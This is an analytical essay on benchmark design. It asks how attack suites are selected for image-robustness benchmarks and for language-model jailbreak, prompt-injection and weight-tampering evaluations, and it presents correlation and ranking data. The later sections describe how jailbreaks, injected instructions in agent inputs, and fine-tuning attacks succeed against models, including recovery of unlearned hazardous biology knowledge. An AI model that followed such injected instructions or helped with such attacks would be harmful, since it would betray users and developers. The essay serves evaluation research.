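In August 2019, Kang and colleagues recommended four attacks as a varied starting point. They had found that scores for Fog, Gabor and Snow were highly correlated, and they included only Fog of the three.

The later version took all three. It introduced a single score, mUAR (mean Unforeseen Attack Robustness), which averages a model's UAR over six attacks:

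$$\mathrm{mUAR} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left[\mathrm{UAR}(L_1)+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Elastic})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{JPEG})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Fog})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Snow})+\mathrm{UAR}(\text{Gabor})\right]$$

Half of this score comes from the 2019 cluster. A defence that gained 20 points against each of Fog, Snow and Gabor would raise mUAR by 10, but a plain average over the 2019 suite by only 5. If the 2019 correlations were right, the second suite was larger but less balanced.

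mUAR left out L-infinity and L2 attacks because developers commonly train against them, so they could not count as unforeseen. The omission had nothing to do with correlation among attacks.

How strongly mUAR correlated with the baseline, UAR against L-infinity, depended on the models. Kang and colleagues list both scores for an undefended network, six networks trained against L-infinity attacks and six trained against L2 attacks. The correlation is 0.79 across all thirteen, 0.999 across the L2-trained networks and 0.34 across the L-infinity-trained ones. Among the L-infinity-trained networks, raising the training distortion from 8 to 32 improved UAR against L-infinity but cut mUAR from 42.2 to 31.8. Kang and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks were fitting the L-infinity attack at the expense of everything else.

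### Eight attacks from nineteen

The 2023 version kept Elastic, JPEG, Snow and Gabor, dropped L1 and Fog, and added four attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues built a pool of nineteen attacks, all outside the usual norm limits on pixels, and chose eight "core" attacks so that evaluations would run quickly. Their criteria were "diversity and effectiveness across model scale". The second requires an attack to still do damage to large networks, which they checked on ConvNeXt-V2 networks of increasing size. They kept the other eleven for tuning defences and for fuller evaluations.

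The four new attacks are Wood, which overlays concentric rings on the image; Glitch, which greys the image and shifts its colours in horizontal bars; Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons; and Pixel, which averages the colours within blocks. Each attack runs PGD on the settings that generate the distortion, such as the darkness of a polygon's border, and a norm limit on those settings controls the attack's strength.

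The score also changed. UA2, or Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy, is a plain average of accuracies:

$$\mathrm{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Here *f* is the model, and ε_A is a fixed distortion size for attack A. Each attack has low, medium and high settings, and the main results use medium. Unlike mUAR, UA2 doesn't divide by the accuracy of a specially trained network, so attacks on which models differ a lot have more influence on the ranking. In the results below, the standard deviation across models is 20.5 points under JPEG and 5.0 points under Pixel.

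Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as expected accuracy over a distribution of attackers, then set that distribution to the eight core attacks with equal weights. The suite therefore matches its stated population by definition, but the eight attacks may not resemble those a deployed classifier would face.

Human raters could still recognise most of the attacked images. They chose the right label for 91.2% of them on average, compared with 95.4% of clean images. They did worse on Glitch, where they got 80.2% right and called 16% of the images corrupted or ambiguous. Some of the drop in model accuracy under Glitch may therefore come from images that are hard for people too.

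### Correlations with the baseline

The table gives accuracies in percent for the ten models that Kaufmann and colleagues list in full. L-infinity accuracy is measured under PGD with a limit of 4/255. DINOv2, ConvNeXt-V2 and Swin are modern networks without adversarial training. CutMix trains a model on pictures with patches pasted in from other pictures. The last row is calculated from the columns above it.

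| Model | L-infinity | Snow | JPEG | Wood | Pixel | Glitch | Gabor | Kaleidoscope | Elastic | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 15.3 | 14.2 | 14.3 | 39.7 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 29.9 | 46.2 | 42.6 | 27.7 |
| ViT, L-infinity-trained | 57.1 | 27.1 | 52.6 | 47.2 | 11.9 | 13.8 | 19.5 | 8.1 | 26.3 | 25.8 |
| ConvNeXt, L-infinity-trained | 58.0 | 30.2 | 39.0 | 47.9 | 9.7 | 12.9 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 23.8 | 22.3 |
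| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 34.4 | 15.5 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 16.1 | 39.1 | 19.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2, huge | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 23.8 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 42.5 | 17.7 |
| Swin | 0.0 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 24.6 | 6.9 | 16.2 | 32.0 | 6.0 | 31.4 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 34.1 | 15.4 | 39.7 | 19.4 | 9.7 | 12.2 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 11.9 | 13.9 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 38.9 | 15.6 | 6.9 | 23.9 | 5.2 | 14.4 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 11.8 | 10.0 |
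| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 15.5 | 6.7 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| **Correlation with L-infinity** | | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.20 | −0.24 | −0.24 | 0.44 |

Snow and JPEG correlate strongly with the baseline, Wood correlates moderately, and the other five have near-zero or slightly negative correlations. The eight-attack mean has a correlation of 0.44 with the baseline, so L-infinity accuracy accounts for about 19% of the mean's variance.

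An evaluator who wanted to save computing time could reasonably decide to drop Snow and JPEG based on the bottom row. The correlation of the six-attack mean with the baseline would then be 0.01, compared with 0.44 for the full suite. Dropping Elastic and Kaleidoscope instead would give 0.71. These are the lowest and highest correlations among the 28 ways to remove two of the eight attacks. The average over all 28 is 0.42, so having fewer attacks explains almost none of the drop from 0.44 to 0.01.

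The rankings move as well. Each entry below is the mean accuracy, with the model's rank in brackets.

| Model | All eight attacks | Without Snow and JPEG | Without Elastic and Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 27.7 (1) | 32.2 (1) | 22.2 (3) |
| ViT, L-infinity-trained | 25.8 (2) | 21.1 (4) | 28.7 (1) |
| ConvNeXt, L-infinity-trained | 22.3 (3) | 18.3 (6) | 25.4 (2) |
| ConvNeXt-V2, large | 19.2 (4) | 24.9 (2) | 16.4 (5) |
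| ConvNeXt-V2, huge | 17.7 (5) | 23.4 (3) | 12.4 (7) |
| Swin | 15.2 (6) | 19.5 (5) | 14.0 (6) |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 13.9 (7) | 9.3 (8) | 16.5 (4) |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity-trained | 10.0 (8) | 9.5 (7) | 11.2 (8) |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 6.1 (9) | 7.6 (9) | 5.1 (9) |
| ResNet-50 | 1.6 (10) | 2.1 (10) | 1.3 (10) |

Without Snow and JPEG, the top three models have had no adversarial training, and a reader might conclude that modern architecture and pretraining do more for robustness than adversarial training. Without Elastic and Kaleidoscope, the top two are adversarially trained. Only the bottom two places are the same in all three columns.

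JPEG still adds information despite its correlation of 0.89 with the baseline. The two hardened ResNet-50s differ by only 4.8 points under the baseline but by 32.8 points under JPEG, and JPEG alone accounts for all of the L2-trained network's lead in UA2.

### The attacks that don't track the baseline

Pixel, Glitch, Gabor, Kaleidoscope and Elastic have an average correlation of 0.70 with one another and about −0.09 with L-infinity accuracy. This roughly fits Campbell and Fiske's criterion that the parts of a new test should correlate with each other but not with the old test. It suggests that the five attacks share something that L-infinity accuracy misses, and that the low correlation doesn't just come from averaging five unrelated kinds of noise.

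Part of the shared cause may be that better classifiers cope better with odd-looking pictures. Mean accuracy over these five attacks has a correlation of 0.67 with accuracy on clean pictures, while L-infinity accuracy has a correlation of −0.52 with it, since adversarial training tends to lower clean accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues welcome the positive correlation and report that progress in computer vision has partly tracked unforeseen robustness.

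But clean accuracy can't be the full explanation. Of two ConvNeXt networks with 198 million parameters each, the second-generation one was only 1.5 points more accurate on clean pictures (85.8% against 84.3%), yet its UA2 was 19.1 against 10.6. In the large table, the plain ResNet-50 and the hardened ViT are less than a point apart in clean accuracy, but the ViT does far better under all eight attacks.

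Snow and Gabor were in the same cluster in 2019, but their correlation across these ten models is −0.03. Across the four adversarially trained models alone, it is 0.88. The 2019 correlations also came from adversarially trained models, so the two results may be consistent. Four models are too few to establish this, and Kaufmann and colleagues had since changed how both attacks work. Still, an evaluator who dropped Snow or Gabor as a duplicate based on the 2019 clusters would have lost an attack that behaves quite differently from the other on modern undefended networks.

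### Limits of ten models

The calculated selection effect is exact for these ten models, but the correlations are much weaker evidence about models in general. The Fisher transformation gives a 95% interval of −0.27 to 0.84 for the correlation of 0.44. For the six attacks left after dropping Snow and JPEG, the interval is −0.62 to 0.64.

The ten models are also not a random sample. Kaufmann and colleagues chose them from the Pareto frontier, meaning models that no other model beats on every measure, and added several ResNet-50s for comparison. Choosing from a frontier tends to lower the correlation between the measures that define it, because models that do badly on all of them are excluded. If L-infinity accuracy was one of those measures, this selection may have made UA2 look more distinct than it is. The added ResNet-50s, two of which do badly on everything, have the opposite effect.

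Five of the ten models score 0.5% or less under L-infinity, so the baseline doesn't distinguish between them, though their UA2 ranges from 1.6 to 19.2. The same models score 0.2% or less under JPEG, and this cluster near zero produces much of JPEG's correlation with L-infinity. Among the four adversarially trained models, JPEG's correlation with L-infinity falls from 0.89 to 0.54, while Snow's stays at 0.98.

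Among those four models, the correlation between UA2 and L-infinity accuracy is 0.90, and dropping Snow and JPEG raises it to 0.96. The near-zero correlation after removing these two attacks therefore depends on including undefended models. With only four models, the confidence interval around 0.90 runs from −0.44 to 1. The four are also effectively two pairs, two modern networks that do well on both measures and two ResNet-50s that do worse on both, so architecture could be producing most of the agreement.

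The correlation of 0.44 for the whole table therefore hides a difference between hardened and undefended models. The baseline seems to predict UA2 fairly well for hardened models, but it doesn't predict UA2 at all for undefended ones because nearly all of them fail the baseline completely.

### A baseline attack that failed

The exception among the undefended models is DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a very large set of unlabelled images. It ranks first on UA2 and kept 15.3% accuracy under the L-infinity attack. (One summary table in the paper gives 27.7%, but the full results and the appendix both give 15.3%.) Kaufmann and colleagues found this result suspicious, so they attacked the model again with AutoAttack's two versions of APGD.

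| Model and attack | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, PGD | 16.7% | 15.3% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2, APGD with cross-entropy | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| DINOv2, both APGD attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, PGD | 46.8% | 38.9% | 23.9% |
| L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, both APGD attacks | 43.6% | 33.8% | 18.4% |

DINOv2 had no L-infinity robustness; PGD had failed to find adversarial examples that existed. There was a sign of this in PGD's own results. Quadrupling the perturbation limit should normally make an attack much more effective, but DINOv2 lost only 2.3 points, while the hardened ResNet-50 lost 22.9.

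Setting DINOv2's L-infinity accuracy to zero, with the rest of the table unchanged, lowers the correlation between UA2 and the baseline from 0.44 to 0.33. The weak baseline attack had therefore made the new benchmark look slightly less distinct from the baseline. With the same change, the correlation is −0.10 when Snow and JPEG are left out and 0.63 when Elastic and Kaleidoscope are left out. The gap between these two selections is hardly different from before.

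The larger worry is about DINOv2's first place. All eight core attacks search with PGD, the method that had just failed on this model, so its accuracies under Kaleidoscope and Elastic, the highest in their columns, could be too high for the same reason. The AutoAttack result doesn't settle this, since those runs searched only for L-infinity changes to pixels, but it gives good reason to rerun the eight attacks with a stronger search before treating DINOv2 as the most robust model. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend AutoAttack over PGD as the baseline for future comparisons. They also report that UA2 varies by 0.1 points or less between random seeds, which shows that the score is repeatable but doesn't rule out a search that gets stuck in the same way every time.

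### "Correlated, but distinct"

Kaufmann and colleagues describe norm-limited robustness and unforeseen robustness as distinct, though they report that the two correlate among adversarially trained models. They base the claim mainly on models that don't fit this pattern. ConvNeXt-V2-large, for example, has zero accuracy under L-infinity attacks but a UA2 of 19.2, while the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50 has 38.9% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and a UA2 of 10.0.

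This evidence is stronger than the correlation. It needs no assumption about how the ten models were sampled, and it holds even for the least favourable choice of suite, which omits Elastic and Kaleidoscope. On that suite, ConvNeXt-V2-large still leads the hardened ResNet-50 by 16.4 to 11.2. Ranking these two models by their L-infinity scores alone would give the wrong order for their average on the core attacks.

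UA2 measures the worst case within each attack and then averages across attacks, so a model can rank well with no defence against one of them. If an attacker could choose among all eight attacks, a model's accuracy could not exceed its lowest accuracy under any single attack. That limit is 14.2% for one of the ten models in the table and at most 8.1% for the other nine. It is zero for ConvNeXt-V2-large, which gets nothing right under JPEG. For the hardened models, the lowest accuracy is always under Kaleidoscope.

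The second line of evidence is that some training methods beat plain adversarial training on the new benchmark. On CIFAR-10, combining L-infinity training with PixMix, which mixes training photographs with other images, raised UA2 from 37.3 to 45.1. Meta Noise Generation reached 51.1. The main text compares that score with 21.4 for an L2-trained network, but the appendix lists an L-infinity-trained network at 39.8, so the gain over the best norm-trained baseline is 11.3 points. These results would be better evidence that UA2 is distinct from L-infinity robustness if the same table gave L-infinity accuracies, because a method that improved both would also be consistent with a strong correlation between them.

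Kaufmann and colleagues also compared UA2 with ImageNet-C, the benchmark of random corruptions. They ran their attacks on six ResNet-50s, once with random settings and once with optimised ones. With random settings, the models that did well were mostly those that did well on ImageNet-C. With optimised settings the order was nearly reversed, and the two adversarially trained networks had the best UA2 despite having the worst ImageNet-C results. The L2-trained network fell from 43.2% under random settings to a UA2 of 13.9, while the plain ResNet-50 fell from 55.2% to 1.6. Even for an attack that looks like weather, such as snowflakes, resistance to the optimised version depends on much the same training as resistance to norm-limited noise.

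The abstract of the October 2023 version states that existing robustness measures "do not capture unforeseen robustness", which is a stronger claim than the body of the paper makes. The claim is fair for undefended networks, at least for L-infinity accuracy, but for adversarially trained networks it is hard to reconcile with the correlation that the same paper reports.

### Did the choice of attacks create the distinctness?

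Correlation with the baseline isn't among the published reasons for the core set. The inclusion of Snow and JPEG is evidence that the set wasn't selected for low correlation, since anyone who wanted UA2 to look unrelated to L-infinity accuracy would have removed those two first. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023), a version prepared for the machine-learning conference ICLR a month earlier, presents the benchmark as a way to find defences that work on attacks outside the training set and doesn't claim distinctness in its abstract.

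The earlier choice of which attacks to include in the candidate pool influenced the correlation most. The pool contains no L-infinity, L2 or L1 attacks on pixels. As a rough illustration, suppose all three were added to the core set, and every model scored the same under each of them as it does under L-infinity. The mean over the resulting eleven attacks would then have a correlation of 0.86 with the baseline, instead of 0.44. Assuming equal scores exaggerates how similar the three norms are.

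A benchmark of attacks that developers haven't trained against can reasonably leave out norm attacks, but the 0.44 then applies only to attacks outside the norm limits. Readers who take it as the relation between L-infinity accuracy and robustness in general will underestimate the baseline.

Choosing only eight of the nineteen attacks could have raised or lowered the correlation. Three of the eleven left out are close to ordinary PGD: Edge applies it to the pixels at the edges of objects, Prison to the pixels of grey bars across the picture, and HSV in a different colour space. If these correlate with the baseline as Snow does, including them would raise the correlation. Whirlpool and Klotski move parts of the picture around, as Elastic does, and including them might lower it. Running the eleven on the same ten models would show which happened, and would take little more compute than the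 original evaluation.

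## Attack suites for language models and agents

In ImageNet-UA, the size of every distortion is fixed and every answer can be checked against a label. Evaluators of language models can do neither, because an attacker may type anything and somebody has to judge the text that results. The usual attack on a chat model is a jailbreak, a prompt written to get the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. Against agents, which are language models that use tools such as e-mail or a web browser, a common attack is prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads while working for someone else.

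### Access and graders

Attacks on language models have no distortion size to cap, so evaluators describe attackers by their access to the model and the effort they spend. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tests seven open models with three widely used attacks, one for each level of access: the model's replies alone, some of its output probabilities, or its full internals. A suite chosen this way covers every level of access but includes only one method of attack at each.

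The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a grader, normally another language model, judges successful. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that with older graders, which looked for set phrases, changing the length of the replies could change the success rate by up to 30%. They also tested graders on awkward replies, such as a refusal followed by compliance or a harmless paragraph on another subject, and many of the graders in earlier use failed.

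Grading is still a source of error. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its language-model judges tended to mark safe replies as unsafe. If a grader mistakes one model's style for unsafe content under every attack, that model will look weak throughout, and the attacks will seem more correlated than they are.

### How designers chose the attacks

HarmBench took 18 attack methods from 12 papers and ran them on 33 models, using a list of 510 harmful behaviours. Its ranking uses the average success rate. No attack worked on every model, but each model was vulnerable to at least one, so a worst-case score would have been poor for all of them.

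HarmBench, like AttackBench's collection of image attacks, includes more attacks from some families than from others. Seven of its sixteen text-only methods use numerical optimisation to search for an effective string of text, and three of those seven are versions of one attack. An unweighted average over the sixteen would give the optimisation family 44% of the weight.

The choice of attacks can have a large effect on rankings. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against the attack that appears in three versions. That attack then succeeded 5.9% of the time against the new model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two Llama 2 models. A suite of only the three versions would have ranked the new model first by a wide margin. Averaged over all the attacks, however, both Llama 2 models did better than the new one. Training had helped less against dissimilar attacks, including those in which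 another language model writes the prompts.

Maple and colleagues started from a taxonomy instead. To test eight open-weight models, they sorted known jailbreaks by how they work and picked twelve attacks to cover the categories. They left one attack out of the results because their grader couldn't handle it, which reduced coverage of the content framing and deception category.

Their score, the Resilience Gap, is a model's share of safe replies to plain harmful requests minus its share when an attack disguises the same requests. On average, unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smallest models had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the other five must have averaged roughly zero if every model counts equally. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without one. Maple and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that a model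 may recognise the form of a jailbreak and refuse regardless of what the prompt asks for.

Some designers have drawn their attack suites for agents from public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) selected 4,700 prompt injections covering 44 behaviours, with up to five for each behaviour-model pair, and tested 19 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) sampled up to nine successful attacks per pair, for a total of 2,679 across 41 behaviours.

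Competition entries show what motivated people try, which a list of papers can't. But if a suite keeps only the entries that worked, a model from the competition faces prompts selected because they beat it, while a newer model faces only prompts that beat other models. At least two of the 19 models in the 2025 benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, were newer models that had not been in the competition. Scoring each model only on prompts written against other models would make the comparison fairer.

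| Suite | Attacks | Models | Selection rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 18 methods | 33 | Published methods, from 12 papers | Average success rate |
| *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* | 4,700 prompts | 19 | Up to 5 strong competition entries per behaviour and model | Success as the number of attempts grows |
| *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* | 3 methods | 7 | One per level of access | Success rate |
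| Maple and colleagues | 12 methods, 11 scored | 8 | Coverage of a taxonomy | Average change from plain requests |

The 2025 agent benchmark comes closest to a worst-case score. Most of its agents broke the rules on nearly every behaviour within about 10 to 100 attempts, which can happen even when few individual attempts succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 5%, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred.

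The rule "keep the strongest attack" selects different attacks depending on how strength is measured and which model is attacked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, ranks attacks by their average success across models and by how evenly they work across them. Only one of the three attacks with the highest averages, between 58% and 67%, was also among the two most even. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which counts a success only if four of five judges agree, the strongest attack was not the same for every model. A simple persuasion attack succeeded in 7.63% of attempts against Fable 5.1 but only 0.42% against Fable 5. Fable 5.1 faced two of the study's four attack families, so a fair comparison of the three models uses only those two.

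### Fixed prompts and adaptive attackers

A fixed suite contains prompts that somebody wrote before seeing the defence, whereas a real attacker can study the defence and adapt. Fixed suites therefore tend to overstate robustness, as Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* when strong adaptive attacks defeated all twelve defences they tested. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) still treats fixed tests as a useful baseline measure of vulnerability. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) makes the stricter assumption that the attacker always knows the defence, and it flags the one defence for which an adaptive attack was beyond its budget.

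Two sets of fixed prompts may rank today's models identically because no developer has yet trained against either. Once a developer trains a model on one set, its scores on that set can improve while its scores on the other stay the same. A correlation between the two sets is therefore limited evidence that a suite can leave one out.

Some designers try to prevent this by keeping their attacks secret. Maple and colleagues don't disclose theirs, partly to stop developers from tuning models to the test and partly to avoid helping attackers. The 2025 agent benchmark is a private leaderboard that its designers plan to refresh through new competitions. But outsiders then can't work out how the attacks correlate or what results a different selection would have given. Maple and colleagues keep the evidence for review by authorised auditors and trusted researchers, who could check both.

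### Resistance along a few dimensions

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed public evidence on how language-model attacks correlate. It compares five input-space attacks, which change only the prompt, with six tampering attacks, which change the model's weights or internal activations. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with it. For a model behind a company's interface, Che and colleagues use tampering as a stress test, harsher than the attacks the model is expected to face.

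Their main experiment used unlearning, which is training meant to remove a particular kind of knowledge, here hazardous biology. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model during training with each method. Adding one published model brought the total to 65. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, so this experiment needed no grader. The table shows accuracy for the best version from each method.

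| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input-space attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| GradDiff | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

With RepNoise, the best prompt recovered one point of accuracy, while the best tampering attack recovered 36. An evaluator who tried only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. TAR resisted tampering best, but it also badly damaged the model's ability to hold a conversation.

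Che and colleagues then asked how many separate kinds of resistance the 65 models showed. They applied principal component analysis to the models' results on the eleven attacks, giving more weight to models that had unlearned well without losing general ability. This method finds the weighted combinations of attack results that vary most across the models. Three combinations accounted for 89% of the variation. If the eleven attacks had been unrelated and equally variable, three combinations would have accounted for 27%.

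The five input-space attacks correlated strongly with one another (0.78 to 0.97). By the formula for equivalent uncorrelated attacks, together they are equivalent to at most 1.2 uncorrelated attacks. Tampering attacks had weaker and more varied correlations, both with one another and with the prompt attacks. Attacks with similar algorithms mostly clustered together, with some exceptions. Two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers, some hazardous and some not, resembled each other less than prompt attacks resembled attacks on internal activations. Pruning the model's weights and fine-tuning it on harmless text behaved much like prompt attacks that don't use gradients.

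These correlations are less certain than they would be with 65 independent models, because eight versions from one training run are hardly independent. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat their p-values as formal tests. For a correlation of 0.78, the Fisher interval is 0.66 to 0.86 if all 65 models are treated as independent, but 0.17 to 0.96 if only the eight methods are.

They repeated the analysis for jailbreaks with nine versions of the same Llama model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Three components accounted for 96% of the variation, which is less impressive than it looks because nine models can vary along at most eight components.

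### Predicting attacks that the defender has not seen

A small suite would be more useful if its results predicted those of other attacks. The success rates of four of the tampering methods (changes to the input embeddings, changes to internal activations, pruning and harmless fine-tuning) tended to rise and fall with those of the prompt attacks. Fine-tuning on biology papers instead gave a cautious estimate, since the better of two such attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

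A cautious estimate may still rank models poorly. Across the eight methods in the table, the gains from the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack have a correlation of only about 0.4, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.9. Knowing that fine-tuning can recover 30 or 40 points is therefore little help in predicting which model will resist prompts.

For a stricter test, the UK AI Security Institute supplied an attack that only its affiliated co-authors knew. Correlations with this attack were weaker, though pruning and harmless fine-tuning still predicted its success to some extent. Fine-tuning on biology papers matched or beat the institute's attack on 60 of the 65 models. Che and colleagues also tried a different test of biological knowledge, where most of the tampering attacks predicted little, so findings from one task do not necessarily apply to another.

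Finally, they used regression to predict the success of the strongest prompt attack on a model from the results of a few other attacks. They held out all the models from one unlearning method at a time to simulate testing a model trained in an unfamiliar way. With four predictors, allowing tampering attacks among the predictors raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. The best sets of three predictors each included at least one tampering attack and usually mixed several types. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions of average success, as opposed to worst-case success.

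Part of the improvement is a selection effect. Che and colleagues compared the best set of prompt attacks with the best set from all the attacks. With five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks available, there are 5 ways to choose four predictors from the prompt attacks and 330 ways to choose four from all eleven. The 330 sets include the 5, so the best of them can't do worse, and the larger number gives many more chances for a set to do well by luck. However, Che and colleagues argue that their test understates the value of tampering. The two most effective prompt attacks had a correlation of 0.88, and a truly new attack may not resemble the known ones so closely.

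An evaluator with little compute could reasonably conclude that three or four attacks of different kinds will reproduce most of the differences among models like these. The tampering attacks also needed little compute. Fine-tuning took at most 16 forward and backward passes through the model, whereas the gradient-guided prompt searches took thousands of forward passes.

The number of dimensions found depends on which attacks are in the pool. If Che and colleagues had run only the five prompt attacks, whose correlations are at least 0.78, a single component would have accounted for at least 82% of the variation in standardised scores. They might have decided that one attack was enough, and they would have missed the difference between models that resist fine-tuning and models that don't. An attack outside their eleven could also reveal another dimension, and no analysis of the eleven can rule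 that out.

Che and colleagues had already excluded many-shot and translation attacks from the pool because they consistently failed. This saves compute, and an attack that fails on every model can't distinguish between models. But all 65 models were derived from one original model, and the excluded attacks might work on a different one. Specialised benchmarks also leave attacks out. *TamperBench* (2026) is a suite of tampering attacks, while Maple and colleagues exclude tampering from their benchmark. Both choices are sensible, but either benchmark alone shows only part of a model's weaknesses.

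### When the baseline is general capability

*Safetywashing* compares a benchmark with general ability rather than with an older robustness test. If a safety score rises whenever a model's general ability improves, a developer can present that improvement as progress on safety, the practice the title names.

The method starts with 26 chat models and twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning. After putting the tests on a common scale, the researchers find the single combination of tests along which the models differ most. It accounts for about 71% of the variation, and a model's position along it is its capabilities score:

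$$\text{Capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Here *B* is the table of standardised results, with a row for each model *i*, and *PC*₁ contains each test's weight. Finally, the researchers compute the rank correlation between these scores and the models' scores on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer. They call a correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, they cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests.

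| Robustness test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ANLI (questions chosen because they fooled earlier models) | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE (questions with altered wording) | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ (stronger alterations) | 0.46 |
| Gradient-guided jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by another language model | −0.43 |

More capable models handle confusing questions better, but they were no better at refusing jailbreaks and may have been slightly worse. The correlation was −0.31 across 26 models, with an interval from roughly −0.63 to 0.08. All three sets of jailbreaks are fixed prompts from HarmBench, the same for every model, so the results may not hold for adaptive attacks.

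*Safetywashing* recommends that new safety benchmarks report this correlation, and that designers look for safety properties that don't follow capability. Reporting the correlation is useful, but requiring a low one would reward designers for leaving attacks out. AdvGLUE++ is 0.06 above the 0.40 threshold. Its designers could probably get under it by removing the alterations that capable models handle best, and the benchmark would then count as distinct even though no model's safety had changed.

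Combining attacks can have the same effect as leaving some out. Scores on AdvGLUE++ have a correlation of 0.46 with capability, and scores on the jailbreaks written by another language model have a correlation of −0.43. If a designer standardised the two sets of scores and averaged them, these correlations would nearly cancel, and the combined score would seem unrelated to capability.

Whether such an omission is legitimate depends on what the benchmark is for. *Safetywashing* is mainly about where researchers should put their effort, and they can reasonably put less into a weakness that will disappear as models improve. But a company deciding whether to deploy a model this year still needs to know about that weakness.

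The choice of models affects these correlations too. Among image classifiers, *Safetywashing* reports 0.98 for ImageNet-A, a set of difficult natural photographs, and −0.42 for PGD. The first figure comes from 63 ordinary models and the second from 64 models that are nearly all adversarially trained, many of them copies of one design trained to different degrees of robustness. Since adversarial training tends to raise accuracy under PGD and lower it on clean pictures, one would expect a negative correlation in that group. The relation can also change from one generation of models to the next. In the jailbreak results in *Safetywashing*, which cover models released by 2024, more capable models tended to be easier to jailbreak. Maple and colleagues found in 2026 that smaller models lost more safety under attack, though they tested only eight models and call the finding tentative.

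## How to check that a suite is representative

A suite can only be representative of a stated population of attacks, such as the attacks people already use, all the attacks a threat model permits, or attacks nobody has invented yet.

To check that a suite represents the attacks in use, an evaluator needs records of real attacks, with counts to weight them by. These records go out of date because attackers respond to defences. For example, Kaufmann and colleagues describe online advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

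To represent everything a threat model permits, a suite needs a worst-case score and a strong search, because the attacker may use any method within the limits. When Kaufmann and colleagues replaced their gradient-based search with a random one that used 1,000 forward passes per image, measured accuracy rose from 7.2% to 74.1%.

Evaluators can't sample attacks that don't exist yet, so they can only test whether the suite predicts results under attacks they left out of it.

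The choice of population can reverse a ranking. Kaufmann and colleagues ran their eight core attacks on several networks in two ways. In one, the attacker had full access to the network. In the other, the attacker prepared the images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and then tried them on the target.

| Network | Mean accuracy, full access | Mean accuracy, images prepared on a ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-small, L-infinity-trained | 21.4% | 50.4% |
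| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 12.2% | 67.7% |
| ViT-small | 6.5% | 60.0% |

The hardened network ranks first against attackers with full access and last against attackers without it, partly because its accuracy on clean pictures is lower. Each column is correct for the population of attackers it covers.

Once the evaluator has named the population, they can use seven checks to see how well the suite represents it. The checks are listed in the order an evaluator would run them.

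### Fix the pool and the rule first

The evaluator writes down the candidate pool, the settings of each attack, the rule for choosing the suite, the baseline and the models before anyone computes a correlation with the baseline. If the rule involves a random draw, the evaluator also records the seed. Similarly, *SaltBench* (2026), a benchmark for software work that a machine can verify, drew its test population with a seed committed to in advance, recorded its predictions, and added every later change as a dated amendment.

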